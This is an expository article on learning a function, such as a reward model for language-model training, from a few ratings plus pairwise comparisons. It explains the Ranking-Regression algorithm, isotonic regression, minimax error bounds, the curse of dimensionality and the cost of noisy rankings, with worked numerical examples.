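# Combining ratings with pairwise comparisons to learn from human feedback: error rates and the curse of dimensionality

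## Ratings, comparisons and the difficulty of estimating a function

A person judging quality can give a single item a number, which is a *rating*, or say which of two items is better, which is a *comparison*. A *ranking* orders a whole set of items from lowest to highest value, whether a person supplies it directly or a program assembles it from comparisons. Statisticians have modelled comparisons for about a century, mostly to score a fixed list of objects. Estimating a function is harder because the function must return a value for any item from its description, including items that nobody has judged.

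People often compare items more accurately and with less effort than they rate them, but a comparison gives only the direction of a difference, not its size. *Regression with Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) therefore combines a small number of ratings with a much larger number of comparisons. Its motivating examples include a materials scientist who must run a costly experiment to measure a new material's quality but can often judge easily which of two recipes will turn out better, and a doctor who finds it easier to say which of two patients is sicker than to assess either one precisely. How many ratings the comparisons save depends on how hard the function is to learn from ratings alone and on what the comparisons leave undetermined.

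### Scoring the answers of an AI system

A company that wants a program to score an AI assistant's answers the way people would can collect ratings or pairwise comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert illustrates both with a question about France. An annotator in the rating task reads one answer, which names Paris as the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower, and gives it 4 out of 5. The annotator in the comparison task sees the single word "Paris" next to a fuller reply and picks the fuller one. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice trains on comparisons and treats ratings as secondary.

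The program the company wants is a *reward model*, which developers train on human judgements to give an AI system's output a numerical score. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it stands in for the human judge. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores on average. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is imperfect and training hard against it can exploit its faults.

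Most reward models are language models with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. That layer takes as input a long list of numbers, called features, that summarise the prompt and the answer together. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. A reward model is therefore a function of hundreds or thousands of inputs, which could greatly affect how much data it needs.

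### The function and the error

Write X for the description of an item, a list of d features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the standard setup a rating y of that item satisfies

y = f(X) + ε.

Here f(X) is the average rating that items with features X would receive; statisticians call f the *regression function*. The term ε is the rating noise, which averages to zero. In the running example, it includes the effects of the strict annotator, the tired one, and anything else that moves a single score away from the average.

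From m rated items a method produces an estimate f̂ of the function. The usual measure of its quality is the *mean squared error*, or error for short:

error = E[(f̂(X) − f(X))²],

where E denotes an average over the training data and over a new, randomly drawn item X. The comparison is with the average rating f(X), so the error can shrink towards zero even though individual ratings remain as noisy as ever. If the noise has variance 1, an error of 0.01 means that the estimate typically misses by about 0.1, a tenth of the noise in one rating.

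A method can estimate one function well and another badly, so theorists judge it by its worst-case error over a class of functions. The *minimax rate* is how fast the smallest achievable worst-case error falls as the data grow. No algorithm can beat this rate, so if it is slow, the only ways to get a faster one are to assume more about the function or to collect another kind of data.

Some assumption is necessary from the start, since otherwise a rating of one answer would carry no information about any other. The usual one is that similar items have similar values:

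|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖^s, with 0 < s ≤ 1.

The double bars denote the distance between two items' features, L is a constant, and s is the smoothness. Functions with s = 1 are called *Lipschitz*, and their slope never exceeds L. Functions that meet the condition only for a smaller s are called *Hölder*, and they can change more sharply over short distances. With L = 1, two items at distance 0.01 can differ in value by at most 0.01 if s = 1, but by as much as 0.1 if s = 1/2.

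### How many ratings a general function needs

The natural way to score a new answer is to average the ratings of answers like it. Take all the rated answers within some distance h of the new one. Their true values may differ from the new answer's by up to Lh^s, which contributes a squared error of order h^(2s). They are also few in number. If the m rated answers lie spread over the whole d-dimensional cube, about m·h^d of them fall within distance h, and the average of that many noisy ratings still has a variance of about 1/(m·h^d). The total is roughly

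h^(2s) + 1/(m·h^d).

A wider neighbourhood raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal at h = m^(-1/(2s+d)), where the error is m^(-2s/(2s+d)). Rakhlin (2018), in *Lecture 18 Local Methods*, gives this argument for the Lipschitz case, where the rate is m^(-2/(2+d)).

The exponent has a large effect, as a numerical example shows. If s = 1 and we ignore constants, then for an error of 0.01 the first term requires h = 0.1 and the second requires 100 ratings in every neighbourhood. A line of length 1 contains 10 neighbourhoods of that width, a unit square contains 100, and a ten-dimensional unit cube contains ten billion.

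| Features (d) | Neighbourhoods of width 0.1 | Ratings needed, Lipschitz function | Ratings needed, linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^12 | 1,000 |

This exponential growth in the data requirement is the *curse of dimensionality*. With ten features, halving the error of a Lipschitz estimate takes 64 times as many ratings.

*Nonparametric Regression* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2019) states a lower bound for every possible method, with the same exponent as the error of local averaging. The classical proof divides the cube into cells of side h = m^(-1/(2+d)) and takes f to be flat except for a bump in some of the cells. Each bump is about as tall as the Lipschitz condition permits, which is roughly h. Each cell contains around m·h^d = 1/h² ratings, so the noise in the cell's average is also about h, as large as the bump.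 No analysis of the ratings can therefore reliably determine which cells have bumps, and an error of order h² remains.

*Lecture 11* (Pleiss, 2025) illustrates the same difficulty geometrically. Suppose points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and a smaller ball around the centre contains the nearest tenth of them. The smaller ball has a radius of 0.32 in two dimensions, 0.79 in ten and 0.98 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, therefore, most of the nearest points are almost as far from the centre as the others.

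Taken literally, the formula requires 10^4098 ratings for a reward model with 4,096 features. Developers do train useful reward models, so their functions cannot be worst-case Lipschitz functions on a full cube. Tibshirani and Wasserman suggest that functions met in practice often satisfy stronger assumptions, at least approximately. The items may also occupy only a small part of the feature space. If they lie on a smooth surface of dimension r, then r replaces d in the rate. In Pleiss's example, a nearest-neighbour method with 60,000 examples classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with 97.3% accuracy. The ratings-only rate, which *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) credits to Stone's 1982 work, is best read as the rate when smoothness is the only assumption. Analysts can obtain a faster rate by assuming, for instance, that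 f is a sum of functions of one feature each.

The most common strong assumption is that f is linear, a weighted sum of the features. The minimax error is then of order d/m. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that ordinary least squares attains the minimax error exactly, and that with noise variance σ² this error is at least σ²d/(m − d + 1) whatever the distribution of the features. An error of 0.01 with noise variance 1 therefore requires about 100 ratings per feature, as in the last column of the table. For 4,096 features, that is about 410,000 ratings, which is expensive but conceivable. This figure is relevant to reward models because their final scoring layer is linear in its features, although developers usually train the features too.

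The number of ratings needed therefore grows exponentially with d for a general function and in proportion to d for a linear one. To reduce this number, Xu and colleagues replace most of the ratings with a ranking, which raises the question of why any ratings are needed.

### What error-free comparisons leave open

Even if annotators compared every pair of answers without error, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the answers by value. For any strictly increasing function g, g(f(x)) is greater than g(f(z)) exactly when f(x) is greater than f(z). Every comparison therefore has the same result under f and g(f), so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two.

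For example, a question might have three answers. Answer A is correct and complete, B is correct but incomplete, and C is wrong.

| Answer | Value on the first scale | Value on the second scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

On both scales, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The omission in B is a minor flaw on the first scale and nearly as bad as being wrong on the second. A thousand more annotators would give the same three preferences. Since the two possible values of B are 6 points apart, any estimate of B must be off by at least 3 points on one of the scales. A single rating of B, even with noise of a point or so, would nearly always show which scale is right.

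Xu and colleagues state that comparisons identify the function only up to "certain" increasing transformations. Not all transformations are possible, because knowing that f is Lipschitz with a given constant L rules out any that would make it steeper than L. But halving every value keeps the function within the class and leaves every comparison unchanged, so f still cannot be estimated consistently from comparisons alone. Ratings do not have this limitation, and with enough of them, comparisons are unnecessary.

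Whether the missing scale matters depends on the use. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the correct order. This is enough for choosing the best of several candidate answers, but not for comparing average scores. An assistant that always gives answer B scores 8 on one scale and 2 on the other, while an assistant that gives A half the time and C the other half averages 5 on both. The order of the three answers therefore does not determine which assistant is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach the corresponding conclusion for reinforcement learning in general. They find that error-free comparisons provide only ordinal information, which is not enough to find the best course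 of action when outcomes are partly random.

The scale of the scores also matters in training language models, because training balances higher scores against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Doubling every score has the same effect on the result as halving the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, only the order of the scores would matter, since the model could give the top-scoring answer to every prompt.

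### The Bradley–Terry model

Real annotators do make mistakes, and developers of reward models usually add an assumption about how. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their values:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the values of the two items. If A has the value 2 and B the value 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%: roughly 27 comparisons in a hundred will favour the worse answer. Values of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference enters.

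This formula is an added assumption about how errors arise, and the order of the items does not imply it. Xu and colleagues do not make this assumption, partly because it can allow an analyst to recover values without any ratings, a result they consider unnatural.

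## Estimating a function from a perfect ranking and a few ratings

Without a model such as Bradley–Terry, comparisons give only the order of the items, so the scale has to come from ratings. In *Nonparametric Regression with Comparisons*, Xu, Muthakana and colleagues (2018) proposed *Ranking-Regression*, an algorithm that takes the order from comparisons and the scale from ratings. The later *Regression with Comparisons* contains a longer analysis of it. The simplest case is a perfect ranking, which puts every pair of items in the right order. Real rankings contain mistakes, and the next section covers their effect.

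### The algorithm

The analyst starts with n items drawn at random, the features of each and a perfect ranking of all n. The analyst also picks m of the items at random and asks for one rating of each. Usually m is much smaller than n. Ranking-Regression then has four steps:

1. Put the n items in the order of the ranking.
2. Smooth the m ratings so that they never decrease along the ranking.
3. Give each unrated item the smoothed value of the nearest rated item below it in the ranking.
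4. To predict the value of a new item, find the ranked item with the most similar features and use its value.

The new item in step 4 has features but no rating or place in the ranking. Steps 1 to 3 don't use features, so they run the same way however many features each item has. This is the basic reason the number of ratings need not grow exponentially with d.

### Isotonic regression on six ratings

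The smoothing in step 2 is *isotonic regression*, a standard technique for fitting a sequence that can only rise or stay level. Write y₁, …, y_m for the ratings in the order of the ranking. Isotonic regression finds the values v₁, …, v_m that minimise

(v₁ − y₁)² + … + (v_m − y_m)², subject to v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_m.

Take twelve answers from an AI assistant, in order from worst to best. An annotator has rated six of them on a scale from 0 to 10, and in the order of the ranking the ratings are 3, 5, 6, 1, 8 and 7. The ranking is perfect, so the 1 cannot be accurate unless the 3, the 5 and the 6 before it are all too high. The fit can be found by working from left to right and averaging whenever a value is lower than the one before it:

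- The ratings 3, 5 and 6 are already in order.
- The 1 is lower than the 6, so both become 3.5. This is lower than the 5 before them, so all three become the average of 5, 6 and 1, which is 4. The 3 is lower than 4, so the averaging stops there.
- The 8 is higher than 4 and stays.
- The 7 is lower than the 8, so both become 7.5.

Step 3 then fills in the other six answers.

| Place in the ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
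|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | – | 3 | – | 5 | 6 | – | – | 1 | – | 8 | 7 | – |
| Smoothed rating | – | 3 | – | 4 | 4 | – | – | 4 | – | 7.5 | 7.5 | – |
| Value after step 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If a new answer has features closest to those of the answer in place 7, its predicted value is 4. The answer in place 1 has no rated answer below it, so the algorithm uses 0. This choice is arbitrary but has little effect, because when the rated items are selected at random, only about 1/m of the ranked items lie below all of them.

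Suppose the true values of the six rated answers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Smoothing then reduces the mean squared error of the ratings from 4.5 to about 0.6. Most of the improvement comes from the answer with a rating of 1, whose true value is 5. The two rated answers just below it in the ranking received 5 and 6, and averaging with them raises its estimate to 4. When the ranking is perfect, smoothing can never increase the total squared error. It replaces the ratings with the nearest non-decreasing sequence, and because the set of such sequences is convex and contains the true values, this cannot increase the distance to the true values.

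Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, give an explicit formula for the fit, which makes it possible to check a single value. For the answer in position j among the rated ones,

v_j = min over b ≥ j of [ max over a ≤ j of the average of y_a, …, y_b ].

Blocks of ratings that contain the third rated answer can end at the third, fourth, fifth or sixth rating. The largest block averages for these four endpoints are 6, 4, 5 and 5.5, respectively. The smallest of these is 4, as in the table.

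Isotonic regression also has no setting to tune, whereas local averaging works well only with the right neighbourhood width h. The ratings determine the blocks in isotonic regression. These blocks tend to be long where the true values are nearly level and short where the values rise steeply.

### The accuracy of the smoothed ratings

A rough calculation gives the error of this step. Suppose the m true values rise evenly by a total of V, and the rating noise has variance σ². Averaging b neighbouring ratings leaves a noise variance of σ²/b. Over those b places the true value rises by about Vb/m, which adds a squared error of order (Vb/m)². The two are equal when b is (σm/V)^(2/3), and the error is then of order

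(σ²V/m)^(2/3).

With σ² = 1, V = 1 and m = 1,000, the blocks contain about 100 ratings and the error is about 0.01.

The same bound holds, up to a constant and a smaller term, for every non-decreasing sequence, including those that rise unevenly. This is the main result that Guntuboyina and Sen review. Averaging over a fixed number of neighbours, b, would not achieve this bound if the true values stayed level and then jumped by V at one point. The average would blur the jump, so about b of the m values would be wrong by an amount of order V. The error would then be of order b/m + 1/b, which is m^(-1/2) at best. Isotonic regression avoids this loss because a block boundary can fall at the jump.

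For a Lipschitz function of one feature, the ratings-only rate is also m^(-2/3). The ranking in effect replaces the d features with one, the item's place in the order.

Some sequences are much easier to estimate. If the true values take only a few distinct levels, the error is close to 1/m, apart from a logarithmic factor. This could matter for answers that fall into a few grades of quality, such as wrong, incomplete and correct. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen, 2013) shows that rates faster than m^(-2/3) are possible even for some sequences with about as many levels as points. Nobody has yet worked out which smooth functions of the features produce these easier sequences, and Xu and colleagues list the question among their open problems.

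### The error bound and its two terms

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues bounds the error of the whole algorithm under a perfect ranking:

error ≤ C₁ · m^(-2/3) · log²n · log m + C₂ · n^(-2s/d).

The function must meet the smoothness condition of the previous section with 0 < s ≤ 1, and its values must lie between −M and M for some constant M. The items must also cover the feature space fairly evenly, with a density that stays between two positive constants. We call m^(-2/3) the *rating term* and n^(-2s/d) the *resolution term*.

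The proof follows the path of a prediction. Let X be a new item and X′ its nearest neighbour among the n ranked items. The prediction for X is the value that step 3 gave to X′, so it can go wrong in two ways: X′ may have the wrong value, or X and X′ may differ in true value. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b²,

error ≤ 2·E[(f̂(X) − f(X′))²] + 2·E[(f(X′) − f(X))²].

The resolution term comes from the difference in true value between X and X′. With n points spread over a d-dimensional cube, the nearest one is typically about n^(-1/d) away. The smoothness condition then limits the difference in value to about n^(-s/d), so the squared difference is at most about n^(-2s/d). This term does not depend on the ratings.

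The error in the value of X′ produces the rating term. All n ranked items are about equally likely to be the nearest neighbour of a new item, so this error is roughly an average over the ranking. Because the analyst chose the rated items at random, they are spread fairly evenly along the ranking, and each passes its value to a stretch of about n/m items. The average over n items therefore reduces to an average over the m rated ones, in which each contributes

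- the squared error of its own smoothed rating, and
- the squared gap between its true value and that of the next rated item.

The gap contributes to the error because the ranking places every unrated item in the stretch between two rated ones, so its true value lies somewhere between theirs. The gaps are all positive and add up to at most 2M, the full range of the function, so their squares add up to at most 4M². Dividing by m gives a contribution of at most 4M²/m. It reaches this bound only if the entire range falls in one gap. With M = 1 and 1,000 equal gaps of 0.002, the contribution is 0.000004.

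What remains is the error of isotonic regression. Summed over the m ratings it is of order m^(1/3), so its average is m^(1/3)/m = m^(-2/3). For 1,000 ratings the sum is about 10 and the average about 0.01. (The appendix of a preprint by Xu and colleagues prints the sum as m^(2/3), which would give an average of only m^(-1/3) and would not prove the theorem. The journal version has the correct exponent.)

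Theorem 1 is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for estimating its size. For m = 1,000 and n = 10^10, the logarithmic factors multiply to more than 3,000, so the bound's numerical value is useless. These factors appear because the proof uses worst cases, such as the longest stretch between two rated items, in place of averages. A more careful proof might remove them. The constants C₁ and C₂ may also depend on d, so when Xu and colleagues describe the number of ratings as independent of the dimension, they are referring to the exponent.

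Xu and colleagues show that averaging over any fixed number of nearest ranked neighbours in step 4 gives the same rate, with only the constants in the bound changing. They also found that averaging often predicts better in practice.

### How many ratings the ranking saves

For a Lipschitz function, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the rating term is 0.01 when m = 0.01^(-3/2) = 1,000, whatever the number of features, d. The resolution term is 0.01 when n = 10^d.

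| Features (d) | Ratings without a ranking | Ratings with a ranking | Ranked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10^7 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 1,000 | 10^10 |

The ranking does not reduce the number of ratings needed when there is only one feature, but it cuts that number by a factor of ten with two features, and each further feature multiplies the saving by ten. The ranking must always include the 1,000 rated items, and with up to three features it needs no others, because the formula 10^d requires at most 1,000 ranked items.

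With four or more features, the ranking must be longer than the list of ratings, and its required length grows exponentially with the number of features. The curse of dimensionality now affects the ranking instead of the ratings. With ten features (d = 10), the ranking must contain ten billion items, and halving the error takes 2.8 times as many ratings and 32 times as many ranked items.

The ranked items are still fewer than the ratings they replace, by a factor of 100 in the last row, because overcoming noise with ratings alone takes about 100 ratings in every neighbourhood. One ranked item per neighbourhood is enough because its value is already accurate. It sits between rated items whose values isotonic regression has smoothed using ratings from anywhere in the feature space. For a general target error, the factor is one divided by that error.

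The escape from the curse of dimensionality in the paper's title applies only to the number of ratings. Xu and colleagues state that the number of ranked items, n, must still grow exponentially with the dimension, and that ordinal information is most useful when it is plentiful. The method is therefore most useful where a long ranking already exists or is very easy to obtain, since building one takes more comparisons than there are items to rank. It remains impractical for a worst-case function of 4,096 features, where it would need a ranking of 10^4096 items in place of 10^4098 ratings. If the items lie near a surface of much lower dimension r, the distance to the nearest ranked item should shrink like n^(-1/r), and the ranking could be far shorter. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because it assumes that the items fill the cube.

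Ranking items that already have ratings can also help, but much less when the items have many features. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 ratings and then gets a perfect ranking of the same 1,000 items. With two features, the error falls from about 0.03 to about 0.01. With ten, it falls only from about 0.32 to about 0.26, because the items are so far apart in the feature space that having more accurate values for them makes little difference.

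The method also needs a single ranking that covers all the items. If the data consist of separate rankings with no comparisons between them, for example because each annotator orders a different batch, isotonic regression has to run separately in each batch, using only that batch's ratings. Xu and colleagues give a bound that adds up the batches' rating terms, though an average weighted by batch size seems to be enough, since the nearest neighbour of a new item belongs to only one batch. Even with the average, dividing 1,000 ratings equally among ten batches raises the rating term from 0.01 to 100^(-2/3), or about 0.046. Bringing it back to 0.01 would take 1,000 ratings in every batch.

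### Why no other method does much better

Ranking-Regression uses the ranking in a simple way, and one might hope that a cleverer algorithm could manage with fewer ratings or a shorter ranking. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues rules this out, apart from logarithmic factors. For every method that has m ratings and a perfect ranking of n items, the worst-case error is at least

C · (m^(-2/3) + n^(-2s/d)).

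The proof treats the two terms separately, and in each case it constructs functions that the available data cannot tell apart.

For the rating term, the functions must differ in value but produce the same ranking. Xu and colleagues start from a function that rises with slope L/2 in the first feature and does not depend on the others. They divide the range of that feature into m^(1/3) intervals and add a small bump in some of them. The slope of a bump is never steeper than L/2 in either direction, so the function as a whole does not fall. The classical construction from the previous section, a flat function with bumps in some of the cells, does not work here because items inside a bump would rank above items on the flat part, and the ranking would reveal where the bumps are.

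Every function in this family ranks the items by their first feature, so the ranking contains no information about the bumps, and only the ratings can reveal them. Each interval has width m^(-1/3) and contains about m^(2/3) ratings. The average of those ratings has noise of about m^(-1/3), which is also about the height of a bump. With 1,000 ratings, there are ten intervals of about 100 ratings each, and both the noise in an average and the height of a bump are about 0.1. No analysis can reliably detect bumps of this size, so a squared error of order m^(-2/3) remains. The intervals divide only one feature, so the bound is the same for any number of features.

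These hard functions are ordinary. They are close to straight lines in a single feature, and one would expect their ranking to follow that feature.

To derive the resolution term, Xu and colleagues suppose that the analyst knows the exact values of all n items, which is more than any ranking could provide. They divide the cube into 2n cells and let the function have a bump or no bump in each. With only n items, at least half of the cells contain no item, so the data don't show whether the function has bumps there. The cells have sides of length (2n)^(-1/d), and the smoothness condition allows bumps of height about n^(-s/d), so the remaining error is of order n^(-2s/d). With s = 1, ten features and a million items, n^(-2s/d) is still about 0.06. Only more items or stronger assumptions about the function can reduce this part of the error, however good the judgements are.

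### Very smooth functions

Ratings alone achieve the rate m^(-2s/(2s+d)), which improves as the function becomes smoother, whereas the rating term of Ranking-Regression is m^(-2/3) for every s. For a smooth enough function, ratings alone must therefore have the faster rate. This happens when

2s/(2s + d) > 2/3, or 6s > 4s + 2d, or s > d.

Theorem 1 covers s at most 1 and d at least 1, so ratings alone never have the better exponent. The two exponents are equal only for a Lipschitz function of one feature, which is why the first row of the table shows no saving. For a rougher function, the ranking helps even with one feature. For example, if s = 1/2 and d = 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 ratings without a ranking and 1,000 with one.

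Values of s above 1 describe functions with smooth derivatives. At s = 2, for example, the slope is itself a Lipschitz function. With one feature and s = 2, the ratings-only rate is m^(-4/5), so an error of 0.01 takes about 320 ratings. Ranking-Regression would still need about 1,000, so an analyst would do better to ignore the ranking and exploit the smoothness. With ten features, ignoring the ranking would be better only if s > 10, that is, if the function had at least ten well-behaved derivatives. This limitation of Ranking-Regression therefore matters mainly for problems with few features, where the ranking helps little anyway.

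Step 4 also has a weakness when s > 1. Even a very smooth function changes in proportion to distance wherever it has a slope, so the error from copying the nearest neighbour's value stays at n^(-2/d). Xu and colleagues mention both problems and leave the case s > 1 open. The rating part of Theorem 2 does not settle it, because the bumps in that proof bend too sharply to count as functions with s = 2. A method that used both the ranking and the extra smoothness might beat Ranking-Regression and ratings alone.

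### A simulation with eight features

The theory leaves out constants, so it does not give the number of ratings a particular problem needs. Xu and colleagues tested Ranking-Regression on simulated data with eight features. The true function was a sum of eight terms, one per feature, each linear, cubic, sinusoidal or exponential. They scaled the function to have a standard deviation of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the ratings. They gave the algorithm a perfect ranking of 1,000 items and a varying number of ratings, then measured its error on 1,000 new items.

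An experiment compared Ranking-Regression with ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction, which used only the rated items and either one or five neighbours. One version of this baseline used the same noisy ratings as Ranking-Regression, and another used the exact values. With about 50 noisy ratings, Ranking-Regression predicted nearly as well as the baseline did with the exact values of all 1,000 items.

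The decomposition of the error helps to explain this result. Copying the exact value of the nearest of 1,000 items involves no rating error, so all of its error comes from resolution. If Ranking-Regression nearly matches it with 50 ratings, the rating error must already be small by comparison. The formulas omit constants, so they are only a rough check, but they also give a smaller rating term (50^(-2/3), or about 0.07) than resolution term (1000^(-2/8), or about 0.18). More ratings could therefore have reduced the error only slightly. A longer ranking would have helped more, though slowly, since halving the resolution term at d = 8 takes 16 times as many ranked items.

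Xu and colleagues chose nearest neighbours as the baseline because it is widely used and close to optimal for Lipschitz functions. The method assumes only that the function is smooth. But the function in this experiment was a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, and an analyst who knew that could have estimated it from far fewer ratings than nearest neighbours requires. The experiment therefore shows how much a ranking improves nearest-neighbour prediction, but not how much it would improve a stronger method.

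The two could be combined, since only step 4 depends on nearest neighbours. After step 3 every ranked item has a value, and an analyst could fit any other regression method to those values, including a neural network. Xu and colleagues suggest combining their approach with other regression methods but leave this to future work. A neural network would be the natural choice for reward models, because it can use structure in the features that nearest-neighbour prediction ignores. Theorem 1 would not apply directly to this version, but the argument about the first three steps would still hold, so with a perfect ranking a modest number of ratings would be enough to give every ranked item a fairly accurate value.

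## What errors in the comparisons cost

An annotator who compares an AI assistant's answers will sometimes pick the worse one. The analyst may receive a finished ranking with some pairs in the wrong order, or may collect single comparisons, each with some chance of being wrong, and build a ranking from them. Xu and colleagues analyse both cases. The same error rate does more harm in a finished ranking, because an analyst who has the single comparisons can use some of them to correct others.

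### Counting the pairs in the wrong order

The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently. The ranking error ν is the Kendall tau distance from the true ranking as a share of all pairs. Four answers form six pairs. If their true order from worst to best is A, B, C, D, then:

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | ν | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
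| A, C, B, D | BC | 17% | 2 |
| B, A, D, C | AB, CD | 33% | 4 |
| D, A, B, C | AD, BD, CD | 50% | 6 |
| D, C, B, A | all six | 100% | 8 |

A random order has a ν of about 50%. The last column adds up how many places each answer is from its true position. This total is always between one and two times the number of wrong pairs, a classical result used in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (Mao, Weed and Rigollet, 2017).

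### Why a wrong order adds bias

For Ranking-Regression with a ranking error of at most ν, Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues gives the bound

error ≤ C₁ · log²n · log m · (m^(-2/3) + √ν) + C₂ · n^(-2s/d).

Only the √ν term is new, and it does not shrink as the number of ratings grows. If the ranking contains mistakes, the true values decrease at some points along it. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing sequence, so it cannot match those values even when every rating is exact.

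Lemma 4 bounds this bias. At each place in the ranking, the value of the item there may differ from the value of the item that belongs there. If all values lie between −M and M, the squares of these differences average at most 8M²√(2ν) for a ranking with error ν. To prove this, Xu and colleagues show that the average is largest when every value is −M or M, then count how many items such a ranking can put on the wrong side of the jump between the two.

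Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are bad, with value −1, and 500 are good, with value 1. A ranking lists 429 bad answers, then 71 good ones, then the remaining 71 bad ones and 429 good ones. Only 71 × 71 = 5,041 pairs are in the wrong order, about 1% of all pairs, but 142 answers, or 14%, are in the wrong half of the ranking. The number of wrong pairs grows with the square of the number of misplaced answers, which is why the bound contains a square root. The best non-decreasing fit gives all 142 answers the value 0, so the mean squared error over the ranking is 0.14 even with an exact rating of every answer.

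### How much of the damage is unavoidable

A better algorithm might rely less on a faulty ranking. Theorem 6 limits how much it could gain. For a Lipschitz function and the least favourable ranking with error at most ν, every method has a worst-case error of at least

C · (m^(-2/3) + min{ν², m^(-2/(d+2))} + n^(-2/d)).

The upper bound depends on √ν and the lower bound on ν², where ν is the fraction of pairs in the wrong order. At ν = 0.01, these terms are 0.1 and 0.0001, while the rating term for 1,000 ratings is 0.01. An analyst therefore cannot tell from these bounds alone whether having 1% of pairs in the wrong order is harmless or the main source of error.

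The lower bound comes from functions with details that can't be recovered from the ranking. In a simplified version of the construction, the function rises steadily in the first feature and has small bumps of width and height about ν, scattered over all d features. The ranking orders items by their first feature alone, so it contains no information about the bumps. It can misorder two items only when their first features are within about ν of each other, which holds for about a fraction ν of pairs. If ν is below m^(-1/(d+2)), there are also too few ratings to detect the bumps, and a squared error of about ν² remains.

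This construction spreads small mistakes over the whole feature space. Concentrating them does more harm when there are many features. With ten features, a corner of the cube with sides of 0.79 holds a tenth of the items. Suppose every item in the corner has a lower value than every item outside it, and the ranking correctly places the corner items below the rest but in an arbitrary order among themselves. At most 1% of pairs are then wrong. Only the ratings help within the corner, and with 1,000 ratings the ratings-only error is about 0.32. Since a tenth of all items have this error, the overall error is about 0.03, ignoring constants. That is 300 times ν² and a third of √ν, so with many features the true error seems to be closer to the upper bound. The exact dependence on ν appears to be an open problem.

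### Checking the ranking against held-out ratings

An analyst who doubts a ranking can test it. The procedure in Theorem 5 sets aside a second batch of m ratings. The analyst fits the function with Ranking-Regression, then fits it again from ratings alone by averaging nearest neighbours, trying every number of neighbours. The fit that best predicts the held-out ratings wins. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error is at most of order

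m^(-2/3) + min{√ν, m^(-2s/(2s+d))} + n^(-2s/d).

A bad ranking therefore can't do much worse than no ranking. For a Lipschitz function and 1,000 ratings, √ν equals the ratings-only error when ν = 0.1 if there are ten features, and when ν = 0.001 if there are two. With few features, ratings alone already give a low error, so a ranking must be very accurate before using it improves the bound.

The held-out ratings are noisy too, and this could spoil the choice. If the rating noise has variance 1, a fit's average squared miss on 1,000 held-out ratings fluctuates by about 0.045. This fluctuation is of order 1/√m and would swamp a rating term of 0.01. But most of it comes from the ratings' own noise, which is the same for every fit and cancels when the analyst compares scores. For a single held-out rating y = f(X) + ε,

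(y − f̂(X))² − (y − f(X))² = (f̂(X) − f(X))² + 2ε(f(X) − f̂(X)).

The left side is how much the fit's squared miss on a rating exceeds that of the true function. The large term ε² cancels. The remaining noise is proportional to the gap between the fit and the true function, so an accurate fit has a precise score. For a fit with error e, the average over m ratings fluctuates by roughly 2√(e/m), which is less than e whenever e is above 4/m. The held-out ratings can therefore be used to detect any fit whose error is well above 1/m. In the proof, the expected error of the chosen fit is at most four times that of the best candidate, plus a term of order (log m)/m.

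### Building a ranking from unreliable comparisons

The other model, *bounded comparison noise*, concerns individual comparisons. Each is right with probability at least 1/2 + λ, for a fixed λ above zero. The analysis also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. With λ = 0.3, up to 20% of comparisons are wrong, but the ranking an analyst builds from them can be far more accurate than the comparisons themselves.

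Ranking items by pairwise comparison can also be less accurate if the analyst uses an ordinary sorting algorithm. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, divides the others into those above and those below it, then repeats this within each group. An item placed in the wrong group is never compared with the items in the other group. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026), a paper on language models as noisy judges, shows that a single wrong comparison with a pivot puts as many pairs in the wrong order as there are places between the item and the pivot. When each comparison has a small probability p of being wrong, about pn² pairs among n items end up in the wrong order, which is a share of 2p. If 5% of comparisons are wrong, about 10% of the pairs in the ranking are in the wrong order, and adding items does not reduce that share.

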